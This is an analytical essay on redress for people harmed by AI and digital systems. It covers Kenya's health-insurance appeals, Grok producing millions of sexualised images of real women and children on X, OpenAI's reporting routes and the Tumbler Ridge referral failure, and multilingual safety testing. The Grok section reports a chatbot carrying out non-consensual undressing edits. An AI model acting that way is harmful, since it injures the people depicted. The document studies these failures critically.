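In its May statement, the Authority promised clearer premium decisions, shorter reviews, help for people who cannot use the digital channels, and alternative ways to settle disputes. These measures could all help households that appeal, but they would not reveal errors that nobody reports.

In July President William Ruto announced a government plan to abandon means-tested funding for university students. According to allAfrica's *Khalwale Urges Ruto to Scrap SHA, Restore NHIF After University Funding U-Turn* (2026), Senator Boni Khalwale urged the president to apply the same reasoning to health insurance and bring back the old fund.

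The government has kept the test. On 18 November Ruto told parliament that 33.7 million Kenyans were registered, and presented this as evidence that more families had protection from medical bills. A week later the fact-checking organisation Africa Check described the same questionnaire and the same rate of 2.75%. It had asked for the data behind the president's figure, and a State House spokesperson replied that the figure came from a real-time dashboard with "limited access".

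## Grok: sexualised images of people who had not asked for them

In the winter of 2025–26, X users altered other people's photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which also owned the social network X. The altered pictures appeared publicly under the original posters' own posts, so the people in them could often see the harm within hours, whereas a Kenyan household may never learn that its premium is wrong. Since xAI both built the software and ran the site where the pictures spread, people had little doubt about whom to complain to, but few of them seem to have got an answer.

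### From launch to restriction

On 24 December 2025 Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images and videos. When a user tagged Grok under someone's photograph and described a change, Grok's account posted the result as a public reply. According to Harrison Dupré, in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images*, the feature worked without the permission or knowledge of whoever had posted the original. Requests to undress women and girls rose sharply from about 28 December, and grew enormously after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. *Elon Musk AI’s Fake Nudes Are a Provocation Too Far* (Olson, 2026) describes how Julie Yukari posted a New Year's Eve photo of herself in a red dress with her cat, and how versions showing her nude were circulating on X within hours.

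Dawn's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot is facing widespread backlash on X* (2026) reports that Reuters counted 102 attempts to use Grok to put people, mostly young women, into bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January. Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with seven more. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, which would have made it harder for a victim to prove who had asked for a picture.

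Musk at first responded with laughing emojis. On 3 January he announced that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Neither step applied fully to Grok's separate app and website, where journalists could still generate nude images of real people the next day.

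xAI had received a warning months earlier. In August 2025 civil-society and child-safety groups wrote to the company that its image generator was close to unleashing a flood of non-consensual deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images of real people. According to Reuters, xAI ignored them.

### How many images

The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate each estimated how many sexualised pictures Grok's account posted. The Times published its estimate in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The Center is a non-profit that Musk had unsuccessfully sued in 2023 over its research on X.

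| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of women, men or children |
| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | 3.0 million, about 23,000 of them of children |

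The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to pick out the sexual ones, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It presented 41% as a cautious figure and gave no margin of error. The Center's sample contained 12,995 sexualised images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The usual 95% margin for a random sample of that size is

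1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percentage points, which puts the total between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 images. Its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

These margins leave out mistakes in sorting the images, which could matter more. If the Center's AI-assisted analysis wrongly labelled even 5% of all the images as sexual, the total would be too high by about 230,000. The Center also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so some of the pictures of children may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) therefore goes too far when it refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, because the true number could be lower.

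Neither organisation measured how many people the pictures showed or how many of those people had consented. Both counted only what Grok posted on X, so they left out pictures that people made privately in the app. Still, the newspaper's cautious count comes to about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day.

### What a depicted person could do

The obvious step was to report the post to X, but the report button is meant for logged-in users, who have accepted X's terms of service. ABA Journal's *If you want to sue X, it has to be in Texas* reported that since November 2024 those terms have required users to bring lawsuits in northern Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* describes three X users who reported altered pictures of themselves in early January and are now suing. One had found at least six such pictures within two days. The legal scholar Wayne Unger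 wrote in The Gleaner's *Grok produces sexualised photos of women and minors for users on X* (2026) that removal requests had apparently gone unanswered.

Some people addressed Grok instead. Doing so publicly required an X account, though anyone could use Grok's website without one. Dawn found several X users, including the Pakistani journalist Asad Ali Toor, who had told Grok not to alter their photographs, and Grok generated replies agreeing. xAI said that Grok's replies were not official statements. A chatbot also generates each reply from the current conversation, so an agreement in one thread does not affect a stranger's request in another unless the company has built a way to record and apply it.

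People could write to the company without an account. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator who has a child with Musk, asked publicly and privately for the pictures of her to be removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Some of them showed her as a child. She says xAI failed to take the pictures down, and she told the Guardian that her complaints to X's staff had achieved nothing.

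People could go to the police or a regulator without having an account or agreeing to terms of service. In the United States, publishing such images was already a federal crime, but a victim usually had to find out who was behind an anonymous account. In Britain, making one became an offence in February 2026. Regulators moved faster than the police could in most individual cases. On 2 January, India's IT ministry ordered X to act, and by the 5th Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had contacted X and xAI. The regulators were mainly trying to change what the company did, not to get an individual woman's picture removed.

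The last resort was to sue. St. Clair sued on 15 January and asked for an immediate order against xAI. A judge refused and asked why the case should not move to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). On 23 January, other victims filed a proposed class action in California.

Section 230 defeated the Rohingya's claim against Meta, but these plaintiffs may get past it because Grok produced and posted the pictures itself. Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* made the same point about an earlier case in 2025. xAI could reply that users supplied the photographs and the instructions, but altering a photograph to remove someone's clothes goes well beyond recommending it.

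### Whether a request for deletion is a contract

In January 2026 Ars Technica reported an argument that a victim who asks Grok to delete an image may, by using Grok, accept xAI's terms of service, including the clause on where she can sue. She would then lose her best reason for suing near home, which is that she had never agreed to those terms.

Under American contract law, this depends on whether she had reasonable notice of the terms and did something that clearly showed agreement. Many websites have no box to tick and rely on a line of text stating that anyone who signs up or continues accepts the terms. A federal judge in California examined Grok's version in August 2026, in a privacy case brought by a user, Austin Skaggs. Goldman discusses the ruling in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*.

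The judge thought Skaggs should have expected terms, because he had chosen to open an account when Grok did not require one, and had used it repeatedly. But she found that the notice on the sign-up page was in small grey type on black, below a line for existing members, so a new user would have had no reason to read that far. On the chat page, a large empty space separated the notice from the box where people type. She therefore concluded that Skaggs had not agreed to either the 2025 or the 2026 version of the terms, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*.

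A woman who visits the site once, without an account, to ask for a deletion has a stronger case than Skaggs. She never saw the sign-up page and had no continuing relationship with xAI that would lead her to expect terms. By this judge's reasoning, the deletion argument should fail against her.

But another court might disagree, and Goldman expects an appeal. He also says the defects are trivially easy to fix. If xAI moved the notice next to the text box, a later victim who typed the same request might well be bound by the terms. She could still argue, as St. Clair does, that terms about using a service do not cover pictures that other people made of her.

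Victims who already use X face a separate problem, because xAI can rely on X's terms even if they never wrote to Grok. In the class action, xAI says that the three X users twice clicked "Got it" on a notice of new terms and kept using their accounts. The users' lawyers reply that xAI has not shown which screens the users saw, and that it changed the terms during the lawsuit. One of the three users opened his account in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later revisions.

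Courts have so far ruled differently on whether to transfer the cases. A New York judge ordered St. Clair's case moved to Texas and in July refused to delay the transfer, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In late September the judge in California refused to transfer or pause the class action, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported.

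xAI also sued St. Clair for breaking its terms by suing in New York. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Curley (2026), in *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*. In August, seven months after she first went to court, the two sides were still arguing about that suit. Few victims could afford a dispute like this, even if they were likely to win it. xAI could remove the risk for everyone else with one sentence in its terms, stating that a request to remove an image does not count as accepting them.

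### Why xAI acted within weeks

X restricted the feature 15 days after its launch and tightened the restriction six days later. People in Myanmar had warned Facebook for years before it made comparable changes. The kind of harm partly explains the difference. People could understand these pictures without knowing Burmese or Amharic, and journalists could count them remotely. xAI could also stop most of the public posting by switching off one function, while Facebook had to judge millions of posts individually.

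The order of events suggests that outside pressure mattered more than victims' reports. The people now suing in California began reporting pictures in the first days of January. The first restriction came after the European Commission and the governments of India, France, Malaysia and Britain had publicly taken up the matter. The second came three days after Malaysia and Indonesia imposed temporary bans. This timing does not prove why the company acted, and X may have had reasons it did not publish. Publicity helped to change the feature, but it did not give St. Clair a working way to complain. She knew the owner personally and had reporters calling her, and she still could not get her own pictures removed.

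The response was also fast only compared with Facebook's. Six days passed between the Indian order and the first restriction. At the average rate the newspaper gave, Grok would have posted about 1.2 million more sexualised images of women in that time.

Speaking out could make things worse for the person who did it, so someone without a lawyer or a public position might sensibly keep quiet. Nolan (2026), in *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex*, reports St. Clair saying that the more she talked about the pictures, the more of them people made. She also lost her verified status on X and her share of advertising revenue. Jess Asato, a British Member of Parliament, condemned the abuse on 6 January, and from about the 11th users were asking Grok for similar pictures of her. In the class action, xAI asked the court to make the plaintiffs give their real names, but the judge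 refused and found their fear of retaliation reasonable, according to Kim (2026) in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

The outcry did least for people whose pictures never appeared on X. The fourth plaintiff in the class action, who uses the name South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to be an X user. On 26 February she learned that police had arrested her father on charges involving child sexual abuse material. She alleges that he had used Grok to make sexual images from photographs of her as a minor. Nobody had posted them on X, so she had nothing to report until the arrest. The January restrictions also did least to stop private pictures of this kind, since the app and website went on producing them.

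### The 48-hour removal rule

Congress passed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. Its criminal provisions, which apply to people who publish intimate images without consent, took effect immediately. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal procedure, so people targeted in January 2026 could not yet rely on that requirement.

The person depicted, or someone acting for her, can now send the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that she did not consent to its publication. She does not have to be a user. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If it fails, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. The FTC (2026) opened a website for these complaints on the first day. The site also takes complaints about platforms that have no removal procedure.

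The FTC first sent reminder letters to large companies, including X, before the deadline, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. A day after the deadline, it announced warnings to 12 companies that sell "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The companies appeared to have no removal procedure, and the FTC threatened penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC stated in the letters that they were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law. Such penalties go to the government rather than the victim. In January the US Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue, but the House had not taken it up when Harvard Gazette published *How AI deepfakes have skirted revenge porn laws* (2026).

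The Act would cover only some of the January pictures. It defines an intimate image as one that shows uncovered private parts, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct, so an ordinary bikini picture probably falls outside it, however humiliating. IAPP's *Take It Down Act* explains that the law applies mainly to services that "primarily" provide a forum for users' content. X clearly qualifies, but Grok's app is a harder case because someone who makes a picture there may never publish it. To use the Act, the woman must also know that the picture exists and where to find it.

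A quick removal procedure can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, as the false complaints against government critics in Vietnam showed. The Act gives the person who posted an image no way to contest its removal, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith. A platform that risks a fine only for leaving an image up has a strong reason to delete any image someone complains about.

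### Deleting a picture and changing the system

When X deletes a picture from its servers, it does not change the weights, the numbers xAI set during training, in the model that made the picture. The model need not store the victim's photograph, because a user supplies it with each request. Anyone who still has the photograph can make the same request and get another picture. The new picture will differ slightly from the old one, so a search for identical copies will probably miss it.

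Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* put the January rate at 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, Grok would post about 547,000 more in the 48 hours a platform has to remove one.

A developer can intervene at several points:

- The system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives with every request, can tell it to refuse sexual edits of real people.
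- A filter on requests can block certain wording before the model runs.
- A second model can check each finished picture and stop it from reaching the user.
- Retraining can make the model less able or less likely to produce such pictures.

All of these can fail. After the January restrictions, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis on X but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A filter on requests also can't catch what the model adds unprompted. Asato's lawsuit describes a video, made from a television interview, in which a group of men assault her. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), the video contains details that no user had asked for, such as the men pulling up her clothing. If that is right, only a check on the finished video or a change to the model would have stopped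 them.

Her lawyers also allege that Grok's system prompt told it to assume good intent and placed no restrictions on adult sexual content. xAI could have changed such an instruction in minutes, but training would take longer to correct. A lawsuit described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* alleges that xAI uses the abusive pictures Grok generates to train it further. If so, a picture deleted from X might remain in the training data, and deleting it there too would not undo training that had already happened. Neither allegation has gone to trial.

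A report about a single picture can still help correct the system if someone at the developer asks why the system allowed it, but the Take It Down Act does not require anyone to do so. A platform could remove every reported picture within 48 hours and comply fully with the Act without changing the generator.

### Actions aimed at the generator

Asato filed her claim in June 2026 under British data-protection law, which gives her rights over information about herself whether or not she has an account. She later requested an order that xAI delete every copy of the pictures and take permanent technical measures so that Grok cannot generate images of her or train on her data. The order would protect only her, and xAI might have to keep a record of her face to recognise her in new photographs. A rule against undressing any real person in images would not require such a record and would also protect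 people who never sue.

A court in Amsterdam took the broader approach in March and barred xAI from generating such images in the Netherlands. King Law, an American firm that recruits clients for lawsuits against xAI, puts the threatened penalty at €100,000 a day. The city of Baltimore sued xAI the same month. On 23 November, Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reported that two state attorneys general had sued several of Musk's companies over how they designed Grok.

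xAI has continued to put responsibility on its users. In July it sued one of them over abusive images made with Grok, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). It also went to court to block a Minnesota law against nudify apps. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) had little sympathy for the company but agreed that the law reached too far. The judge wanted to know why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was urgent.

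In Britain, Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X. In September, Ofcom (2026) also warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. That duty concerns distribution, so it does not cover the tool that generates the images.

The European Union has gone further. The Commission announced in January that it was investigating Grok under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. A separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle argues that the Digital Services Act should have helped prevent the episode, because it already required large platforms to assess and reduce such risks. She doubts that Europe's main problem was a lack of rules.

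## What chatbot developers offer people who are not their users

The women whose pictures Grok altered could at least see the results, because Grok posted them on X. Most of what chatbots generate stays in private conversations. A man might use a chatbot to write false reports about a former girlfriend or to plan an attack on a school, and his targets cannot see the chat. If they find out, they have to persuade a company whose product they may never have used to look into someone else's account.

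### OpenAI's reporting routes

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, explains on its help pages how to report a harmful chat. These are the main routes:

| Route | Who can use it | What they need | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down button under a ChatGPT message | Someone with the conversation open | The conversation | A "safety or legal concern" |
| Report button on a shared chat | Anyone with the link, signed in or not | The link | Harmful or offensive content, sexual abuse and other reasons |
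| Web form | OpenAI does not mention needing an account | A description, and web addresses "where available" | Breaches of OpenAI's policies, or illegal content |

Unless the user has shared a link, an outsider can realistically use only the web form. She usually has no web address to give, because only the user can open a private chat. On its *Report Content* form, OpenAI asks people who think something is illegal to explain why in detail and, if possible, name the law. It warns that it may be unable to act without enough information.

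OpenAI says that people who submit the form should get a confirmation. Its May 2026 policy page, *Transparency & content moderation*, says the company aims to review reports "as quickly as possible" and will tell people whether it acted, "as appropriate". The page sets no deadline, although the UN's Principle 31 calls for an approximate time frame for each stage. It also gives no figures for how many reports OpenAI receives or acts on. Users whose accounts OpenAI closes can appeal, but the page describes no appeal for someone whose report leads to no action.

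OpenAI keeps the reports confidential, but when it acts on one, it notifies the owner of the content. A stalker who received such a notice could easily guess who had complained.

Some routes depend on where a person lives or what language she reads. OpenAI has separate forms for complaints that it has broken the online-safety laws of Britain and Australia. The first is for "UK users" and the second is for users who live in Australia, so it is unclear whether a British woman who doesn't use ChatGPT qualifies if someone else uses it to harass her. The Malay version of OpenAI's help page *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* gives the instructions in English, under a note in Malay that the article is not yet available in that language. Other help pages may have translations.

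In September 2025 researchers tested the form by filing 20 reports from the account of a 13-year-old in Ireland, all about responses in which ChatGPT had encouraged or enabled self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply in two weeks, which arrived after seven days and did not indicate which report it answered. Because all 20 reports came from one account, OpenAI may have handled them together, so the test cannot show how often the company answers reports in general. Still, a child reporting advice on suicide should not have to wait a week for a reply, or guess which report it answers.

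Developers as a group disclose little about such channels. Academics compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. In the first edition, in 2023, none of the ten developers disclosed significant information about how users could seek redress for harm. A company could have done well on this measure without offering anything to people who were not its users. The average score was 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, but the two are not strictly comparable because the compilers changed some indicators and added companies. In 2025 they again found companies especially secretive about how people use their models after release and what effects this has.

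### A stalking victim's report

A woman who complained to OpenAI about her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT got an answer the next day. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), a request for an emergency court order by her lawyers at Edelson PC, gives her side of the story. According to the filing, after months of heavy ChatGPT use, he came to believe that he had cured sleep apnea and that a trillion-dollar industry felt threatened. He used the chatbot to write dozens of pseudo-psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

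OpenAI closed the user's account in late August 2025, after its safety systems flagged it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and the company upheld the closure, then reversed that decision a day later and apologised for the inconvenience. Doe knew this only because he blind-copied her on his emails to OpenAI.

On 13 November Doe sent OpenAI a notice of abuse that named a ChatGPT user as her stalker and asked for a permanent ban. The company replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling". She heard nothing more and saw no sign that it had acted. He left her voicemails threatening violence, and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat that he sent to her and her family. In January 2026 police arrested him on four felony counts, including bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. He was due for release in April because the state had taken too long to move him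 from jail to a mental-health facility. Doe then sued, and OpenAI agreed to suspend his account. According to her lawyers, it would not commit to telling her if he tried to return, warning others he might have named, or giving her his chats.

A reply within a day would look excellent in statistics like those Meta publishes for its Trusted Partners, but it would have been more useful for someone to look up the man's name and find the flag from August. Doe's report described harassment, and OpenAI had thought the flag was a mistake, but anyone who read both should have been worried. OpenAI may have taken steps that Doe could not see, and its records would show whether anyone connected the two.

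### Harm through other companies' products and downloaded models

Doe knew which chatbot her stalker used, but many people encounter a model inside another company's product. Suppose a letting agency rejects a tenant based on a recommendation from its screening software. A small firm built the software on a large developer's model, which it accesses through a cloud company. The tenant knows only about the agency. If the agency, the software firm and the cloud company each pass on half the complaints they receive, one in eight reaches the developer.

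The developer would then have trouble finding the fault. It sees requests from the cloud company or the software firm, and may have no record that connects any of them with this tenant. The mistake could have come from the model itself, the firm's instructions or the agency's out-of-date records. To find out which, someone has to rerun the same request with the same instructions on the same version of the model. The tenant has none of these, and the companies that do may each have reasons to blame another.

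*Open-weight* models are harder still to trace. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download them and run the model on a private computer. The developer has no logs of these conversations and no account to close. Other people can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, then publish it under a new name. A woman who receives a threatening letter or a fake nude can rarely tell which model produced it. Even if she can, the developer cannot change copies already downloaded, though it can correct the next version and ask websites to stop hosting the worst altered copies.

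### A reporting system for researchers

Software companies have had a similar problem with security flaws, since the same faulty code can end up in many products. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the person who finds a flaw tells the makers privately, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes the details. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) calls for something similar for general-purpose AI.

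They propose a standard report form, so that a developer can reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is without first writing back for basic facts. They also want developers to accept reports about a wide range of flaws, beyond conventional security holes, and to give testers a *safe harbor*, a promise not to sue them or close their accounts if they test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Without that promise, a researcher who shows that a chatbot will help a stalker could be sued or lose her account, because the test itself may break the chatbot's terms of service. Finally, they want shared infrastructure that sends one report to everyone the flaw affects. A prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, and at present the finder has to contact each company herself, if she knows which ones.

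A central office would help with the chain of companies in the tenant's case, because it could notify both the model's developer and the firms that build on it. Each company would also find it harder to say that the problem was someone else's. The office would have to limit what it sent out, since attackers could also use a list of working attacks.

However, the proposal suits researchers much better than injured people. A researcher can choose the request, save the reply and repeat the test. Doe had the reports her stalker sent her, but not the instructions he typed or the version of the model he used. She also wanted things a flaw report does not provide, such as a ban on her stalker and a warning if he came back. The safe harbor would not have helped her, because she had not tested anything.

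People like Doe could still benefit indirectly if someone turned their complaints into flaw reports. A domestic-violence charity might notice that several stalkers had sent similar pseudo-medical reports, and ask a researcher to test how easily a chatbot writes them. The charity would need money for this, as the monitors in Myanmar did.

### What OpenAI noticed before Tumbler Ridge

The people of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, had nothing to report to OpenAI. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself. About two dozen others were injured. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier because of conversations about violence, but had told nobody in Canada.

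Sixteen days after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister. According to the letter, an automated system detected the attacker's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and should be reported to the police. They closed the account but did not refer the case because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The user opened a second account, which was missed by a system meant to catch people returning after a ban. OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then referred it to the police.

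The victims' lawyers accept most of this. They also allege that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). They say OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson PC, a law firm representing victims, cites press reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

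The lawsuits filed in September also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. The complaints make part of this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision, and denied that public relations played any part. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended a referral. The company's internal messages from June 2025 should show whether they did, if the cases get far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain them.

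They may not get that far in California. Families of seven victims sued OpenAI there in April, and 30 people who were at the school sued on 2 September. The same day, OpenAI asked a judge to send the cases to Canada. It argued that police officers, mental-health workers and school officials, along with much of the evidence about what caused the attack, are in British Columbia (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). Later that month the province also sued OpenAI in California. Its attorney general complained that the company had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

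In its lawsuit, the province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). That is possible, but nobody can be sure. Police who visited in June 2025 might have found weapons or persuaded the family to get help, or they might have found a teenager who said she was writing a story. The case for a referral holds despite this uncertainty, because the police could have combined the chats with whatever they already knew about her, which OpenAI could not do.

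### What OpenAI has changed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW. By then the company had changed its rules for referrals. Reviewers no longer need to find a target, a means and a time in the conversation before treating violence as imminent, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would report the account it had closed in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

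In her letter, she dates the work on new criteria to "several months ago" but doesn't say when the criteria took effect. If they took effect before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed, and might have reported this one in time. A company that lowers its reporting threshold should review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still describes the company's standard as "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The word "imminent" is hard to apply to a case like Tumbler Ridge, where eight months passed between the ban and the attack. Unless reviewers now interpret the word very broadly, they could miss another person who plans an attack slowly.

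On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how the number compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also said ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and could end a chat with someone who kept returning to the idea of hurting another person. The company plans to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

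As evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to a report about a farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and police arrested him. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, so the arrest must have been in June, before the quarter in question. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child who could never have reported the danger himself. But the man may have spent almost two months in jail for a fantasy, or for messages that would read differently alongside ChatGPT's replies.

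### Objections to a lower threshold

OpenAI has told the Canadian press that reporting users to the police too readily could distress a young person when officers turn up unannounced. More generally, very few people who talk about violence intend to commit any. Others are writing thrillers, arguing about the news or venting their anger at an employer.

False alarms can accumulate quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack. Software correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in 10,000 other users, about 50,000 people. Human reviewers then decide whom to report. Under a strict threshold, they report half of the planners and one in 1,000 of the others. Under a lower threshold, they report 90% of the planners and one in 100 of the others.

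| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported to police | 45 | 81 |
| Other people reported to police | 50 | 500 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 47% | 14% |

With the lower threshold, police are sent to 36 more planners and to 450 more people who had planned nothing, or 12.5 for each additional planner. Many people would accept this if a false alarm meant a short conversation at the door, but it is much harder to accept if a false alarm means weeks in jail, or armed officers confronting someone in a mental-health crisis. Police who receive six wrong reports for every correct one may also stop taking the reports seriously.

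But in the Tumbler Ridge case, software had already flagged the account and people had read the conversations. If the victims' lawyers are right, the trained investigators wanted to call the police, but others at the company stopped them. OpenAI could have followed its investigators' advice without reporting everyone who mentions a gun.

Privacy is the other main objection. Al-Sibai described in Futurism how many users were furious in 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that staff review threatening chats and may report them. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and someone frightened by his own violent thoughts may stop asking for help if he expects a visit from the police. Meanwhile, a person planning an attack can switch to an open-weight model on his own computer, where nobody will see his chats. Some police forces are also dangerous themselves, and a chat that reached the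 police in Myanmar could get a user arrested for his politics.

Lowering the threshold for referrals would send more people's words to the police, but it would not by itself increase surveillance, because OpenAI already scans conversations and has staff read the ones it flags. The company could limit the damage from additional referrals by sending complete conversations, so that investigators see the context, and by refusing to refer cases to police forces with a record of persecuting critics. The argument about open-weight models is also weakened by the Tumbler Ridge case, in which the attacker had every reason to leave ChatGPT after her ban but opened another account.

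Short of calling the police, OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it detects signs of acute distress. In April it announced a similar feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact to be notified. Both features alert people close to the user, who may be able to help, but a stalker is unlikely to choose the woman he is stalking as his contact.

Psychotherapists have faced this problem for decades. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist who finds a patient seriously dangerous to another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist had told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go, but nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff, the student the patient then killed. OpenAI's reviewers have less information than a therapist because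 they read text from someone they have never met, and they may not be able to identify the person in danger. That is a weak excuse when a user names his target or when the target has already written to the company, as Doe did.

Outsiders cannot yet judge where the threshold should be. They would need to know how many referrals the police found baseless, and how many people went on to commit violence after OpenAI reviewed their chats and decided not to refer them. OpenAI has not promised to include either figure in its first safety report.

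## Safety tests in languages and places developers rarely test

Developers can look for failures before they release a system to the public. To test a chatbot, staff collect *prompts*, the requests a user might type, and run them through the model. A person or a second AI system, called a *judge model*, grades each answer, and the developer reports the share that failed. Because this doesn't require anyone to suffer a harm, recognise it and report it, testing could help people whose complaints rarely reach developers. But the same people can be left out again when the languages are chosen, the prompts are written or the answers are graded.

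Most of this work is in English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety from 2020 to 2024. English received about ten times as much attention as Chinese, and the gap was growing. Researchers rarely studied any other language on its own, and those who tested only English often failed to mention it. The developers of only five of 24 leading models reported any work on multilingual safety.

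Safety training in English carries over only partly to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies, found consistent evidence that models are less safe in *low-resource* languages, which have little text available for training. Models also follow instructions less reliably in these languages.

### How a good average hides a bad language

Suppose a developer tests a model with 9,900 prompts in English and 100 in Amharic:

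| | Prompts | Failed answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,900 | 99 | 1% |
| Amharic | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Pooled | 10,000 | 119 | 1.2% |

Someone who saw only the pooled rate would think the model was about as safe in Amharic as in English. If the next version failed on 40% of the Amharic prompts but its English failure rate fell to 0.7%, there would be about 109 failures in all, and the pooled rate would drop to 1.1%, which would look like an improvement. Yong and colleagues give a real example, in which an average score of 69.32 across languages hid a score of 18.4 in Bengali.

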